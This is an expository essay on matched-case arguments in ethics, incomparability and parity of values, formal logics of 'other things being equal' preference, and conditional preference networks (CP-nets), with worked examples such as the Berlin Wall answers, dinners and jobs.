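Moral philosophers often use a matched pair of cases to find out whether a factor matters. James Rachels did so in 1975 to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expects us to agree that Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's. Since the cases differ only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die, he concludes that this difference has no moral weight of its own. If typical killings are worse, it is because of something else, such as the killer's motive.

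Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejects the inference even if Rachels is right about Smith and Jones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan traces the inference to the assumption that a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. That assumption relies on what he calls the additive assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate effects of its factors.

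The additive assumption would justify the inference. If the badness of an act is v(conduct) + v(everything else), then the difference between killing and letting die in any matched pair is

v(killing) − v(letting die).

Everything else has cancelled, so the difference is the same in every matched pair, and if it is zero in the bathroom case, it is zero in all the others.

Kagan objects that other matched pairs lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose one driver runs over a stranger because swerving would wreck his car, and another leaves an injured stranger to die because driving the only road to her would wreck his car. Many people think the first driver acts far worse. If a single pair were enough to settle whether killing is worse than letting die, different pairs would give contradictory answers. Kagan also asks why moral factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication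 or some other function.

A simple function fits both pairs. Let the badness of an act be the larger of two numbers, one for the motive and one for the conduct. A murderous motive counts 10 and a wish to save one's car counts 1, while killing counts 6 and letting die counts 2. Smith and Jones then both score 10, but the drivers score 6 and 2. Killing matters on this function, but it doesn't change the score when the motive is murderous. Multiplication would not have this effect, because if killing doubled the badness of an act, Smith's act would be twice as bad as Jones's. A factor can make a large difference in one pair and none in another only if something in the second pair cancels or masks it.

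Philippa Foot's examples suggest that such interactions are common. In one, someone can prevent a riot that would kill five people by framing and killing an innocent man. In the other, someone can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Both choices weigh one death against five, but most readers think that framing the man is wrong and turning the trolley is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson came to reject the usual verdict on the trolley, at least when a bystander rather than the driver has to choose. The evidence for interaction therefore depends on judgements that philosophers dispute.

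Rachels's pair still counts against the claim that killing is always worse than letting die, other things being equal, since one matched pair in which they are equally bad refutes that claim. It does not show that the distinction never matters. In *Morality, Mortality* (1996), Frances Kamm defends a form of matched-case argument that allows for this. She accepts that a factor can have different effects in different contexts, and concludes that one well-matched pair in which killing is worse shows that killing and letting die differ in themselves, whereas one pair in which they are equally bad does not show that they are equivalent.

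Kamm also explains why a perfect match is hard to construct. Someone who is left to die loses only the life he would have had with the other person's help, whereas the victim of a killing usually loses a life he would have had without the killer's help. To remove this difference, we would have to compare letting someone die with killing someone whom the killer is already keeping alive, which is not a typical killing.

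Jonathan Dancy gives context a larger role in *Moral Reasons* (1993), where he argues that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him. But if he stole the book from the library, Dancy thinks, your having borrowed it from him is no reason at all to return it to him. On this view, a matched pair can show how a factor counts in that pair, but we need further judgement to tell whether it counts the same way in another.

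### Organic unities

G. E. Moore had denied a similar assumption about value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and mere consciousness each have little value, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. He also thought that punishing a wicked person might make the whole situation less bad than the wickedness alone, even though the punishment adds pain, which is itself bad.

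Moore thought that parts keep the same value when they are combined. In his view, a beautiful object is worth the same whether or not anybody sees it, and the additional value when somebody does belongs to the combination. Dancy thinks instead that a part's value can change with its surroundings. Thomas Hurka distinguished the two views in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998).

Suppose the object alone is worth 1, consciousness alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 10. Moore would analyse the total as 1 + 1 + 8, with the 8 belonging to the combination. Someone who thinks the object gains value from being seen could analyse it as 9 + 1. They agree about the value of every whole, so they would make the same choice between any two wholes. We could not work out which of them is right about the object from a complete record of a person's preferences between outcomes.

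### Options of which neither is better

The additive theorem assumes that preferences are complete, but independence does not guarantee this. A judge might prefer one outcome to another only when it dominates, and have no view on any pair in which the features conflict. Her preferences are transitive and independent for every group of features, but no value function represents them, because a value function either ranks two outcomes or makes them equal.

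Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some valuable options are incomparable even for someone who has thought hard about them. He called such options incommensurable and proposed identifying them by whether one can be improved without becoming better than the other. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Ruth Chang illustrates it in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with a person deciding whether a cup of coffee or a cup of jasmine tea tastes better to her.

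1. She judges that neither the coffee nor the tea tastes better.
2. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea tastes better than the original tea.
3. The more fragrant tea does not taste better than the coffee.
4. If the coffee and the original tea were equally good, anything better than the tea would be better than the coffee.
5. By steps 2 and 4, equality would make the more fragrant tea better than the coffee. Step 3 denies this, so the coffee and the original tea are not equally good.

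Step 4 holds for any complete and transitive preferences, as Bouyssou and Pirlot note. If the other premises are true, the coffee is neither better nor worse than the tea, nor equally good.

Raz concludes that the two cannot be compared. He thinks the person is not missing any fact about which is better, and that her reasons permit either choice. Chang thinks the two can be compared, and that a fourth relation holds between them, which she calls parity. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal.

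Her main argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, whom we may find hard to rank for creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last in the same respect. She argues that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor, such a small improvement cannot make him incomparable with the next. Since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. If neither is better and a small-improvement argument rules out equality, they must be on a par. The argument is weakest at the step from one sculptor to the next, because similar reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

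That resemblance supports the reply that such cases are vague, which John Broome defended in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). If we compare the coffee with a series of teas from dreadful to superb, the coffee is better than the first and worse than the last. Broome holds that for some teas in between, it is neither true nor false that the coffee is better. He argues that this range cannot contain both vagueness and definite incomparability, and he thinks vagueness is more plausible. If he is right, steps 1 and 3 are too strong, because they treat an indeterminate comparison as false.

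Donald Regan, writing in the same year, held that any two values are comparable but that people sometimes can't tell which is greater. On that view, the person in Chang's example mistakes her own ignorance for a fact about the drinks. Chang answers that this is hard to believe about taste, since people usually know which of two drinks tastes better to them. Against Broome, she argues that people can settle a borderline case arbitrarily, such as by tossing a coin to decide whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, but that doing the same with Mozart and Michelangelo would leave something unresolved. She may be right, but her argument relies on a sense of unease that people might also feel about any arbitrary decision that matters to them.

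### What a forced choice records

Someone who has to choose between the coffee and the tea will choose one on any of these views, but what her choice means depends on which view is right.

| How the coffee and the tea compare | What the forced choice records |
|---|---|
| One is better, but she can't tell which | A guess, which may be wrong |
| It is vague whether one is better | One of several acceptable ways to settle a borderline case |
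| They are incomparable | A selection that her reasons permitted but did not determine |
| They are on a par | A selection between comparable options, neither of which is better |
| They are equally good | A selection that any small improvement would have settled |

A single choice cannot distinguish these cases, but a second one, between the coffee and the slightly more fragrant tea, can test for equality. If the original drinks were equally good to her, she should now take the tea. If she still has no reason to prefer it, equality was the wrong description, but her answer doesn't show whether the right one is ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity.

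Several forced choices together can also make a reasonable person look inconsistent. Suppose she trades the more fragrant tea for the coffee, since neither is better, and later trades the coffee for the original tea for the same reason. Her reasons permitted each trade, but she now has a worse drink than she started with. An analyst who treats both trades as strict preferences will rank the coffee above the more fragrant tea and the original tea above the coffee. The person's only definite preference among the three drinks is for the more fragrant tea over the original. Adding it gives the analyst a cycle that no value function can represent.

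## A semantics for "other things being equal", 1991 to 2025

Von Wright's 1963 rules covered how to rewrite a claim such as "correct answers are better than incorrect ones", but did not define when the claim is true. A definition has to start from a person's ranking of complete outcomes and specify which pairs of outcomes matter. Logicians call this lifting, because it carries a preference from outcomes up to propositions. They treat a proposition as the set of outcomes in which it is true, so "the answer is correct" is the set of the four correct answers about the Berlin Wall.

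The computer scientists Doyle and Wellman needed such a definition for planning programs. These programs choose between plans by comparing their possible results. Nobody can rank all of these by hand, so users have to state general preferences. Doyle and Wellman published two early versions of their theory in 1991, one of them with Yoav Shoham, and a more general version in 1994. They assume throughout that the person's ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive.

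### Comparing every pair

On the simplest definition, p is at least as good as q if every outcome in p is at least as good as every outcome in q. Doyle and Wellman use an example about jobs to show that this is too strong. Suppose high-paying jobs are at least as good as low-paying ones, and jobs with short hours are at least as good as jobs with long hours. Compare a high-paying job with long hours to a low-paying job with short hours. The claim about pay makes the first job at least as good as the second, and the claim about hours makes the second at least as good as the first. The two jobs must therefore be equally good, so someone who accepts both claims can't prefer the high-paying job without contradicting herself.

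Their first theorem generalises this to any number of claims of the form "p is at least as good as not-p". It assumes only that, for any two good features, each occurs without the other in some outcome. Under the simple definition, outcomes then fall into at most three ranks. Those with every good feature are at the top, those with none are at the bottom, and the rest are tied in the middle.

The theorem puts six of the eight answers about the Berlin Wall in the middle rank. A correct, concise, rude answer is no better than a correct, long-winded, rude one, because both have to tie with the incorrect, concise, polite answer. So the definition removes the preference for conciseness that it was supposed to express. If we replace "at least as good as" with "better than", the claims contradict each other.

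### Outcomes that count as the same

Doyle and Wellman's solution is to compare two outcomes only if they are the same apart from what is being compared. They use a contextual equivalence, a function that takes the propositions under comparison and returns an equivalence relation, which divides the outcomes into classes. Outcomes in the same class count as otherwise equal for that comparison. By their definition, p ≥ q holds if and only if A ≽ B for every pair of outcomes A and B such that

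- p is true and q is false in A;
- q is true and p is false in B;
- A and B are in the same class.

The strict preference p > q holds when p ≥ q holds but q ≥ p does not. If both p ≥ q and q ≥ p hold, p and q are equally good. The first two conditions exclude pairs in which both outcomes satisfy p, because such outcomes can differ only in whether they also satisfy q, which is a different question.

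For "correct answers are better than incorrect ones", the natural classes group answers that are equally concise and equally polite. There are four classes of two answers each, so the claim involves four comparisons. For "concise answers are better than long-winded ones", the classes group answers that are equally correct and equally polite. The equivalence is "contextual" because it changes with the claim.

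Doyle and Wellman criticise von Wright for overlooking how hard it is to define "all else" by the wording of a formula. Their own earlier version, with Shoham, also relied on wording. In the 1994 theory, the classes are a separate part of the model, so replacing a proposition with a contrived one changes nothing unless someone also changes the classes.

The theory requires its classes to have sharp boundaries, though it doesn't require a list of features. Hansson wanted to compare round and square tables that do not differ significantly in price. A £500 table does not differ significantly in price from a £510 table, nor a £510 table from a £520 table, and so on up to £1,000. Equivalence relations are transitive, so if both tables in each pair are in the same class, the £500 and £1,000 tables count as equal in price. Price bands would avoid this, but then tables at £599 and £601 might not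 count as equal.

The definition also shows why it is risky to split a goal into parts, as planning programs often do. Doyle and Wellman call p a goal if p ≥ ¬p, and they describe an abstract case with four outcomes, which a pair of gloves can illustrate. Someone most prefers having both gloves, then neither, then only the left one, then only the right one. Having both gloves is a goal for her, but having the left glove is not, because she would rather not have it without the right one. A program that fetched the left glove and then failed to find the right one would leave her worse off than if it had done nothing.

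### When no matched pair exists

Doyle and Wellman describe a population of five in which the classes are too small. Four members cover every combination of tall or medium with thin or trim, and the fifth is short and fat. A person weakly prefers taller to shorter and thinner to fatter, other things being equal.

Her claims about weight put tall and thin above tall and trim, and medium and thin above medium and trim. Her claims about height put tall and thin above medium and thin, and tall and trim above medium and trim. By transitivity, tall and thin is also above medium and trim. That settles five of the ten pairs. Her preferences conflict on a sixth pair, tall and trim against medium and thin. The other four pairs all include the short and fat member, who shares neither his height nor his weight with any other member.

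Leaving ties aside, ten rankings of the five members fit everything she has said. The short and fat member comes last in two of them and first in another two.

Her claim that medium height is at least as good as short height is only vacuously true, because no pair could make it false. The same goes for the reverse claim. By Doyle and Wellman's definition, medium and short height are therefore equally good for her, even if she would rank the short and fat member below everyone else. Searching for counterexamples would not reveal the problem, because neither claim has any.

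The definition also makes two propositions equally good whenever one implies the other. For example, no outcome includes owning a spaniel but no dog, so owning a spaniel and owning a dog come out equally good for everyone. Contradictions and tautologies come out exactly as good as every other proposition.

Vacuous claims can also break transitivity. Doyle and Wellman give an example with only two outcomes, one better than the other. "The worse outcome occurs" is vacuously at least as good as a contradiction, and a contradiction is vacuously at least as good as "the better outcome occurs". But the worse outcome is not at least as good as the better one.

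Intransitivity can arise without contradictions. A café might serve tea and juice only in the morning and coffee only in the evening. A customer prefers tea to juice, and every comparison must keep the time of day the same. Then juice ≥ coffee and coffee ≥ tea both hold, because coffee is never available at the same time as the other two. But juice ≥ tea is false.

Leaving out outcomes can even reverse a claim. Doyle and Wellman prove that whenever p ≥ q is false, there is some narrower set of outcomes on which q > p. That set can be a single pair of outcomes that counts against p ≥ q. A judge may like concise answers when they are correct and long-winded ones when they are incorrect. An analyst who looks only at correct answers will find that the judge prefers concise ones, and another who looks only at incorrect answers will find the opposite.

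### Alternatives that settle the same questions

Using possible worlds, as von Wright did in 1972, makes matched pairs hard to find for another reason. Two worlds that obey ordinary causal laws cannot differ only in whether a family's table is round or square, because they will also differ in what the carpenter did and in the marks on the floor.

In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson derives preferences between states of affairs from a ranking of "contextually complete alternatives". Each alternative is a consistent set of sentences. There must be at least two alternatives, and if one contains a sentence, each of the others contains either that sentence or its negation. The alternatives therefore all settle the same questions, but they can leave others open. For a family buying a table, each alternative might state the shape, height, wood and price, but not the carpenter.

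Hansson also changes the rule of conjunctive expansion, which replaces "p is better than q" with "p without q is better than q without p". In *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, he uses p alone instead of "p without q" when q follows from p in the context. Someone who prefers owning a spaniel to owning a dog is then comparing a spaniel with a dog of another breed, which is presumably what she meant.

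Under this rule, contraposition can fail. If she prefers a spaniel to a dog, then by contraposition she also prefers having no dog to having no spaniel. But "no dog" implies "no spaniel", so under Hansson's rule the second preference compares having no dog with having a dog of another breed. A dog lover may prefer a spaniel to other breeds and any dog to none, in which case she has the first preference but not the second.

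Hansson then uses a "representation function" *f* to choose which pairs of alternatives to compare. It selects the relevant pairs from all those in which the first alternative contains the p side and the second contains the q side. p is at least as good as q if the first alternative is at least as good as the second in every selected pair. He suggests that *f* could be based on how similar the alternatives are.

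One way to do this would be to select the most similar pairs available. In the population of five, "medium is better than short" would then no longer be vacuous. The member most similar to the short and fat one is medium and trim, so her preference between these two would decide the claim. But they also differ in weight, so the comparison does not isolate height. If she prefers the medium and trim member, she may care only about weight.

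### Other things equal and other things normal

Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish this equality reading from the normality reading, "other things being normal", with the example of a person who prefers red wine to white unless she is eating fish. Suppose the only dishes are meat and fish, and meals without fish are normal. On the normality reading, the claim that she prefers red wine to white, ceteris paribus, is true because it covers only wines served with meat. On the equality reading, the claim compares wines served with the same dish, whether meat or fish, and it is false because she prefers white with fish.

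When a single condition N defines what is normal, the equality reading amounts roughly to two normality claims, one under N and one under not-N, so it is more demanding in this respect than the normality reading.

But the normality reading is less demanding in another respect, because it doesn't require the meals being compared to be otherwise alike. Van Benthem and colleagues compare every normal meal with red wine to every normal meal with white wine. If pasta and steak are both normal, this includes comparing red wine with plain pasta to white wine with an excellent steak. The problem of comparing every pair therefore remains among the normal outcomes, unless the normal conditions also fix everything else that matters to her.

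Craig Boutilier proposed a normality reading in 1993, based on preferences in the most normal worlds. Doyle and Wellman thought it captured how people use general preferences as defaults, which exceptions do not overturn, better than their own theory did. But under this reading, someone can protect a claim from any counterexample by calling the case abnormal. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that the list of normal conditions does not come from logic and may be infinite or partly unknown. They leave the list to whoever builds the model, and develop the equality reading.

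### A logic with a list of what stays equal

Their logic includes the "other things" in the formula as a set Γ (gamma) of formulas whose truth values must stay the same. Two outcomes agree on Γ if each formula in it is true in both or false in both. The logic has three operators.

| Formula | When it is true at outcome A |
|---|---|
| ⟨Γ⟩φ | φ is true at some outcome that agrees with A on Γ |
| ⟨Γ⟩≤φ | φ is true at some outcome that agrees with A on Γ and is at least as good as A |
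| ⟨Γ⟩<φ | φ is true at some outcome that agrees with A on Γ and is better than A |

Square brackets replace "some" with "every", so [Γ]≤φ means that φ is true at every outcome that agrees with A on Γ and is at least as good as A.

Let A be the correct, long-winded, rude answer about the Berlin Wall, and let Γ contain "correct" and "polite". Then ⟨Γ⟩<concise is true at A if the judge prefers the correct, concise, rude answer to A. When Γ is empty, the formula is true at A if the judge prefers at least one concise answer to A, even if only because that answer is polite.

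When Γ is finite, the new operators are abbreviations. If c means that the answer is correct and Γ contains only c, then

⟨{c}⟩≤φ ↔ (c ∧ ⟨∅⟩≤(c ∧ φ)) ∨ (¬c ∧ ⟨∅⟩≤(¬c ∧ φ)).

Either the present answer is correct and some correct answer at least as good satisfies φ, or it is incorrect and some incorrect answer at least as good satisfies φ. The operators on the right have an empty Γ, so they belong to a basic logic of preference without any "other things being equal" condition. With *n* formulas in Γ, the right-hand side needs up to 2^*n* cases, or 1,024 for ten formulas. The abbreviation saves a lot of writing but doesn't make anything new expressible.

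Van Benthem and colleagues also give axioms for reasoning with Γ directly. Besides standard axioms for the operators, there are three groups:

- If φ is in Γ, then ⟨Γ⟩φ → φ and ⟨Γ⟩¬φ → ¬φ. Whatever is in Γ has the same truth value at the other outcome as it has here.
- If Γ is part of a larger set Γ′, then ⟨Γ′⟩φ → ⟨Γ⟩φ, and likewise for the other two operators. Outcomes that agree on more formulas also agree on fewer.
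- φ ∧ ⟨Γ⟩(α ∧ φ) → ⟨Γ ∪ {φ}⟩α, and likewise for the other two operators and with ¬φ in place of φ. If two outcomes agree on Γ and φ is true at both, they also agree on the larger set that includes φ.

They prove that these axioms are complete for finite Γ, meaning that every formula true at every outcome in every model has a proof.

### Von Wright's five principles again

With these operators, van Benthem and colleagues could finally define von Wright's preference. In the notation used here, where p > q means that p is better, their definition is

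p > q if and only if [∅](p → [Γ]≤¬q),

where Γ contains every atomic proposition that does not occur in p or q. In words, whichever p-outcome we start from, no q-outcome that agrees with it on Γ is at least as good.

This definition expresses preference only if the ranking of outcomes is complete. Suppose a person finds coffee and tea incomparable. Then neither is at least as good as the other, so the definition counts her as preferring coffee to tea and also tea to coffee. Van Benthem and colleagues state that they assume a complete ranking here, and they prove that their basic operators cannot define "every p-outcome is better than every q-outcome" without it. The preference operators lead from an outcome only to those at least as good, so they don't distinguish worse outcomes from incomparable ones.

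To test the definition, they keep the same Γ throughout each of von Wright's principles. The results are mixed.

| Principle | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Yes, if some p-outcome agrees with some q-outcome on Γ |
| Transitivity, from p > q and q > r to p > r | Yes, if a q-outcome agrees on Γ with each matching pair of a p-outcome and an r-outcome |
| Conjunctive expansion | Only from p > q to (p ∧ ¬q) > (q ∧ ¬p) |
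| Disjunctive distribution | Yes |
| Amplification by r | Yes, if r is in Γ |

Asymmetry and transitivity need stricter conditions than van Benthem and colleagues give. For asymmetry, they require only that the model contain at least one p-outcome and one q-outcome, and for transitivity, that it contain an outcome of the middle kind. The café example shows that neither condition is sufficient. The café serves juice and coffee, but never at the same time of day, so juice > coffee and coffee > juice both hold vacuously, which violates asymmetry. Coffee > tea also holds but juice > tea does not, which violates transitivity. On Doyle and Wellman's definition, neither juice nor coffee is strictly better than the other, so asymmetry holds in this example, but transitivity of ≥ still fails.

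Conjunctive expansion fails in the other direction because of outcomes in which p and q are both true. Such an outcome agrees with itself on Γ and is at least as good as itself, so its existence makes p > q false. A person who prefers having a dog to having a cat therefore does not count as having that preference if she could own both. To express her preference, we have to explicitly compare "a dog and no cat" with "a cat and no dog".

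Amplification, the principle that expressed "other things being equal" in 1963, is now a theorem. If r is in Γ, the outcomes being compared agree on r, so the preference claim holds exactly when it holds both where r is true and where r is false.

In the definition itself, however, Γ depends on the formula. As a result, someone can prefer her raincoat to her umbrella without preferring her raincoat to "her umbrella and her boots", even though the second preference seems to follow from the first, since it is about fewer umbrella outcomes. Because "boots" occurs in the second formula, it drops out of Γ. The second claim therefore compares the raincoat without boots to the umbrella with boots, which the first claim did not, and she may prefer the umbrella with boots. Transitivity can fail in a similar way, because Γ changes from claim to claim. If p, q and r are atomic propositions, p > q leaves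 p and q out of Γ, q > r leaves out q and r, and p > r leaves out p and r.

### Infinitely many other things

The completeness proof covers only finite sets Γ, but there may be infinitely many other things to hold equal. In *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, Seligman and Girard (2011) give the example of a person who prefers white wine to red, but not white wine while being beaten with an iron bar to red wine while reading on her deck. Nobody would think to list being beaten with an iron bar among the conditions in advance. Von Wright's rule of holding every unmentioned proposition constant also makes Γ infinite whenever the vocabulary is infinite.

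With an infinite Γ, no system of axioms and ordinary rules can capture everything that follows from a set of premises. Each proof uses only finitely many premises, so in such a system, any contradictory set of statements must have a finite part that is already contradictory. This property is called compactness. Seligman and Girard give a set of statements that violates it. Adapted to preference, the statements are these:

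1. The atomic propositions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are all true at A.
2. Each of them is also true at every outcome better than A.
3. Some outcome is better than A.
4. No outcome that agrees with A on every atomic proposition is better than A.

These statements cannot all be true, because the better outcome in the third must agree with A on every atomic proposition. But any finite part of the list can be true, because it omits at least one atomic proposition on which the two outcomes could differ. So checking any finite number of respects is not enough to infer that everything else is equal.

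Seligman and Girard respond in two ways. The first is to weaken the meaning of Γ. In their "flexible" models, outcomes that count as equal must agree on Γ, but outcomes that agree on Γ need not count as equal. The four statements are then consistent, because the better outcome may differ from A in some respect that the language has no proposition for. Two short axioms are enough for this version, even when Γ is infinite. The first is that formulas in Γ keep their truth value between outcomes that count as equal. The second is that outcomes that count as equal for a larger Γ also count as equal for a smaller one.

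The flexible version suits people whose list of other things ends in "etc.", as Hansson's did. But it lacks the third group of axioms in the 2009 logic. Those axioms let us conclude that two outcomes that are equal for one set of formulas are also equal for a larger set if they agree on the formula we added. Without them, we can still show that two outcomes are not otherwise equal by finding a difference on the list, but we can't show that they are otherwise equal by finding that they agree on the whole list.

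Their other response keeps the original meaning of Γ and looks for cases where finite proofs are enough. They find a complete set of axioms for formulas in which every Γ contains either finitely many atomic propositions or all but finitely many. This covers von Wright's rule, under which the Γ for a claim about coffee and tea contains every atomic proposition except those two. Completeness here guarantees a proof of every logically true formula in this part of the language, but not of everything that follows from infinitely many premises.

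The construction behind the result uses an atomic proposition that the argument never mentions, such as "it is raining in Lima". Since the argument doesn't depend on this proposition, we can choose its truth value in each outcome. When a preference connects two outcomes, we give the proposition the same truth value in both if they count as equal, and different truth values if they don't. The proposition therefore supplies the difference that the flexible models leave unnamed.

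Seligman and Girard conjecture that no complete system of axioms exists for arbitrary infinite sets, even for logically true formulas alone. They are more optimistic about countable sets, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In 2025, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still listed the general case as open.

The computer scientists McGeachie and Doyle give algorithms that convert ceteris paribus preferences over a finite list of yes/no features into a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The numbers make outcomes quick to compare, but they also rank or tie every pair. For the eight answers about the Berlin Wall, the three separate preferences settle only 19 of the 28 pairs, so the utility function must also rank or tie nine pairs that the person's stated preferences leave open.

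In *From Preferences over Objects to Preferences over Concepts*, Obiedkov works in the opposite direction, from choices between objects to preferences about sets of features. He asks whether John, who chooses a strawberry over an apple, would also choose a raspberry over a pear, and whether that would be because he prefers red berries to tree fruit. The first choice alone cannot answer this, because a strawberry and an apple also differ in size, texture and sweetness.

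### Who chooses what stays fixed

The same ranking can make a claim true or false depending on Γ. In this example, a judge ranks the eight answers by correctness first, then by politeness, and by conciseness only to break ties. The claim is that concise answers are at least as good as long-winded ones. The last row of the table assumes that all the concise answers and none of the long-winded ones fit on one line.

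| What stays fixed | Pairs covered | Is the claim true of her? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | No |
| Correctness | 8 | No |
| Correctness and politeness | 4 | Yes |
| Correctness, politeness and fitting on one line | 0 | Yes, and so is the opposite claim |

If Γ, the list of what is held fixed, is empty, we compare every pair, which leaves only three ranks once she makes several such claims. Adding to Γ only removes pairs, so it can never make a claim of this kind false. Anyone can therefore defend a claim about a feature by lengthening the list until no counterexample is left, though the claim becomes vacuous if too much is fixed.

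Van Benthem and colleagues call the Γ currently in use an agenda and study what happens when someone adds to it. Adding a formula removes comparisons between outcomes that differ on it, but doesn't remove any outcomes. They note that adding two formulas is not the same as adding one that combines them, so how the items are written also matters. The separate items "correct" and "polite" divide the answers into four classes. The single item "correct and polite" divides them into two, and puts a correct, rude answer in the same class as an incorrect, polite one.

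Logic is enough to derive all of these consequences and, given the outcomes and Γ, to check whether a claim is vacuous. But the rows of the table are equally coherent, so logic cannot determine which one the judge meant.

In some subjects, the problem determines what belongs in Γ. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Van Benthem and colleagues express this by putting the other players' strategies in Γ and stating, for each player, that no outcome that agrees with the current one on Γ is better for her. There is little room for dispute about this choice of Γ, because a player controls only her own strategy.

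Preferences about features seldom come with such a rule. Von Wright's rule makes Γ depend on the vocabulary, and Hansson's makes it depend on a judgement of which alternatives are relevant. The best evidence of what belongs in Γ may be how the judge reacts to a counterexample. If she says that she prefers concise answers, we can show her a polite, long-winded answer that she ranks above a rude, concise one. Politeness belongs in Γ if she replies that she didn't mean to compare rude answers with polite ones, but not if she withdraws her claim. Her ranking of the eight answers is the same in both cases, so we could not have predicted her reply from it.

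## Preferences that depend on other features: CP-nets, 1999 to 2025

A judge may prefer concise answers when they are correct and long-winded ones when they are incorrect. She has no general preference about conciseness, other things being equal, but her preferences are easy to describe if each is stated with its condition. In 1999, Craig Boutilier and three colleagues proposed storing such conditional preferences in a graph with tables, called a conditional preference network or CP-net. He and colleagues later worked out the theory in full.

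### Independence under a condition

The theory relies on a weaker form of preferential independence. Divide the features into three groups, X, Y and Z. Then X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y, given that Z has the value z, if

x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z

for all values x₁ and x₂ of X and all values y₁ and y₂ of Y. If this holds for every z, X is conditionally independent of Y given Z. For the judge, X is conciseness, Y is politeness and Z is correctness. Her preference about conciseness may reverse between correct and incorrect answers, but among correct answers it has to be the same for polite ones and rude ones.

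In *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011) regard ordinary preferential independence as a strong property that is not very common. In their example, a computer buyer prefers Linux with an AMD processor and Windows with an Intel one. His preference between operating systems depends on the processor but on no other feature of the machine.

To build a CP-net, we ask the person which other features can affect her preference about each feature. These are the feature's parents, and we draw an arrow from each parent to the feature. Then we write a table for each feature, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. The judge's net has a single arrow, from correctness to conciseness, and these tables:

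- Correctness: correct ≻ incorrect.
- Conciseness: if correct, concise ≻ long-winded; if incorrect, long-winded ≻ concise.
- Politeness: polite ≻ rude.

Each row is a ceteris paribus statement on the equality reading. It applies when both outcomes have that row's parent values and differ only in the table's feature. Ten yes/no features with at most two parents each need no more than 40 rows, although they produce 1,024 outcomes. But each extra parent doubles the rows in a table, so a net saves little work for someone whose preferences all depend on one another.

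### A dinner with four outcomes

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate CP-nets with a choice of soup and wine, and this version replaces the soup with a main course. A diner prefers meat to fish. She prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, so the CP-net has an arrow from the main course to the wine. There are four possible dinners, and four pairs of them differ in only one feature.

| Change from | Change to | Why the second dinner is better |
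|---|---|---|
| fish, red | fish, white | white is better with fish |
| meat, white | meat, red | red is better with meat |
| fish, red | meat, red | meat is better than fish |
| fish, white | meat, white | meat is better than fish |

Three of these changes form a chain:

fish, red → fish, white → meat, white → meat, red

By transitivity, each dinner is better than every dinner before it, so the net orders all six pairs, including the two whose dinners differ in both features. If her preference about wine did not depend on the main course, the net would leave one of the six pairs unordered.

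Conditional preferences can thus order more pairs than unconditional ones. The judge's net orders 22 of the 28 pairs of answers about the Berlin Wall, compared with 19 when all three preferences are unconditional. Among equally polite answers, she prefers a correct, long-winded one to an incorrect, long-winded one, and prefers that to an incorrect, concise one. If she always preferred concise answers, the second of these preferences would be reversed.

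But the extra order may be more than the person meant. "Meat is better than fish" applies whatever the wine is, so the diner must prefer meat with white wine to fish with white wine, even though white wine suits the fish and not the meat. Boutilier and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that getting a parent feature wrong is always worse than getting one of its children wrong. This priority follows from holding the wine fixed, though nobody stated it.

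Someone else might say she prefers meat and mean only that meat with red wine is better than fish with white. Suppose she gives a dinner 3 points if the wine suits the dish and 1 point for meat. Meat with red then scores 4, fish with white 3, meat with white 1 and fish with red 0. If both dinners come with white wine, she prefers the fish, so the row "meat is better than fish" is false of her. Her preferences about the main course and the wine each depend on the other.

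Indifference causes a similar problem. Suppose a diner says she doesn't mind whether she has meat or fish, but wants red wine with meat and white with fish. If we treat her indifference as a ceteris paribus statement, it also holds the wine fixed, and the result is a contradiction:

meat, red ≻ meat, white ∼ fish, white ≻ fish, red ∼ meat, red

She presumably meant that she is indifferent between the two dinners in which the wine suits the dish, which is not a matched pair.

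*A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2020) uses CP-nets with indifference to represent rules. An obligation is a strict ceteris paribus preference and a permission is a weak one. In the paper's example, a mayor orders beach houses to have a fence if there is a dog and no fence if there isn't, and allows cats without restriction. The net treats having a cat and not having one as equally good. It ranks having no dog above having a dog, although the mayor's orders express no such preference. Treating these two options as equally good would have made the net contradictory, because the fence rule depends on whether there is a dog.

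### Finding the best outcome

A net is acyclic if nobody can follow its arrows from a feature back to the same feature. Boutilier and colleagues find the best outcome of an acyclic net with a single pass through the features, which they call a forward sweep:

1. List the features so that each one comes after all its parents.
2. Enter any values that circumstances have already fixed.
3. Go down the list and give each remaining feature the best value in the row that matches its parents' values.

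For the diner in the four-outcome example, the sweep selects meat and then red wine. If the kitchen has run out of meat, we start with fish, and the sweep adds white wine. The sweep's running time grows in proportion to the number of features.

The result is better than every other outcome with the same fixed values. The same pass, started from any of those outcomes, ends at this result, and each step either improves the outcome or leaves it unchanged.

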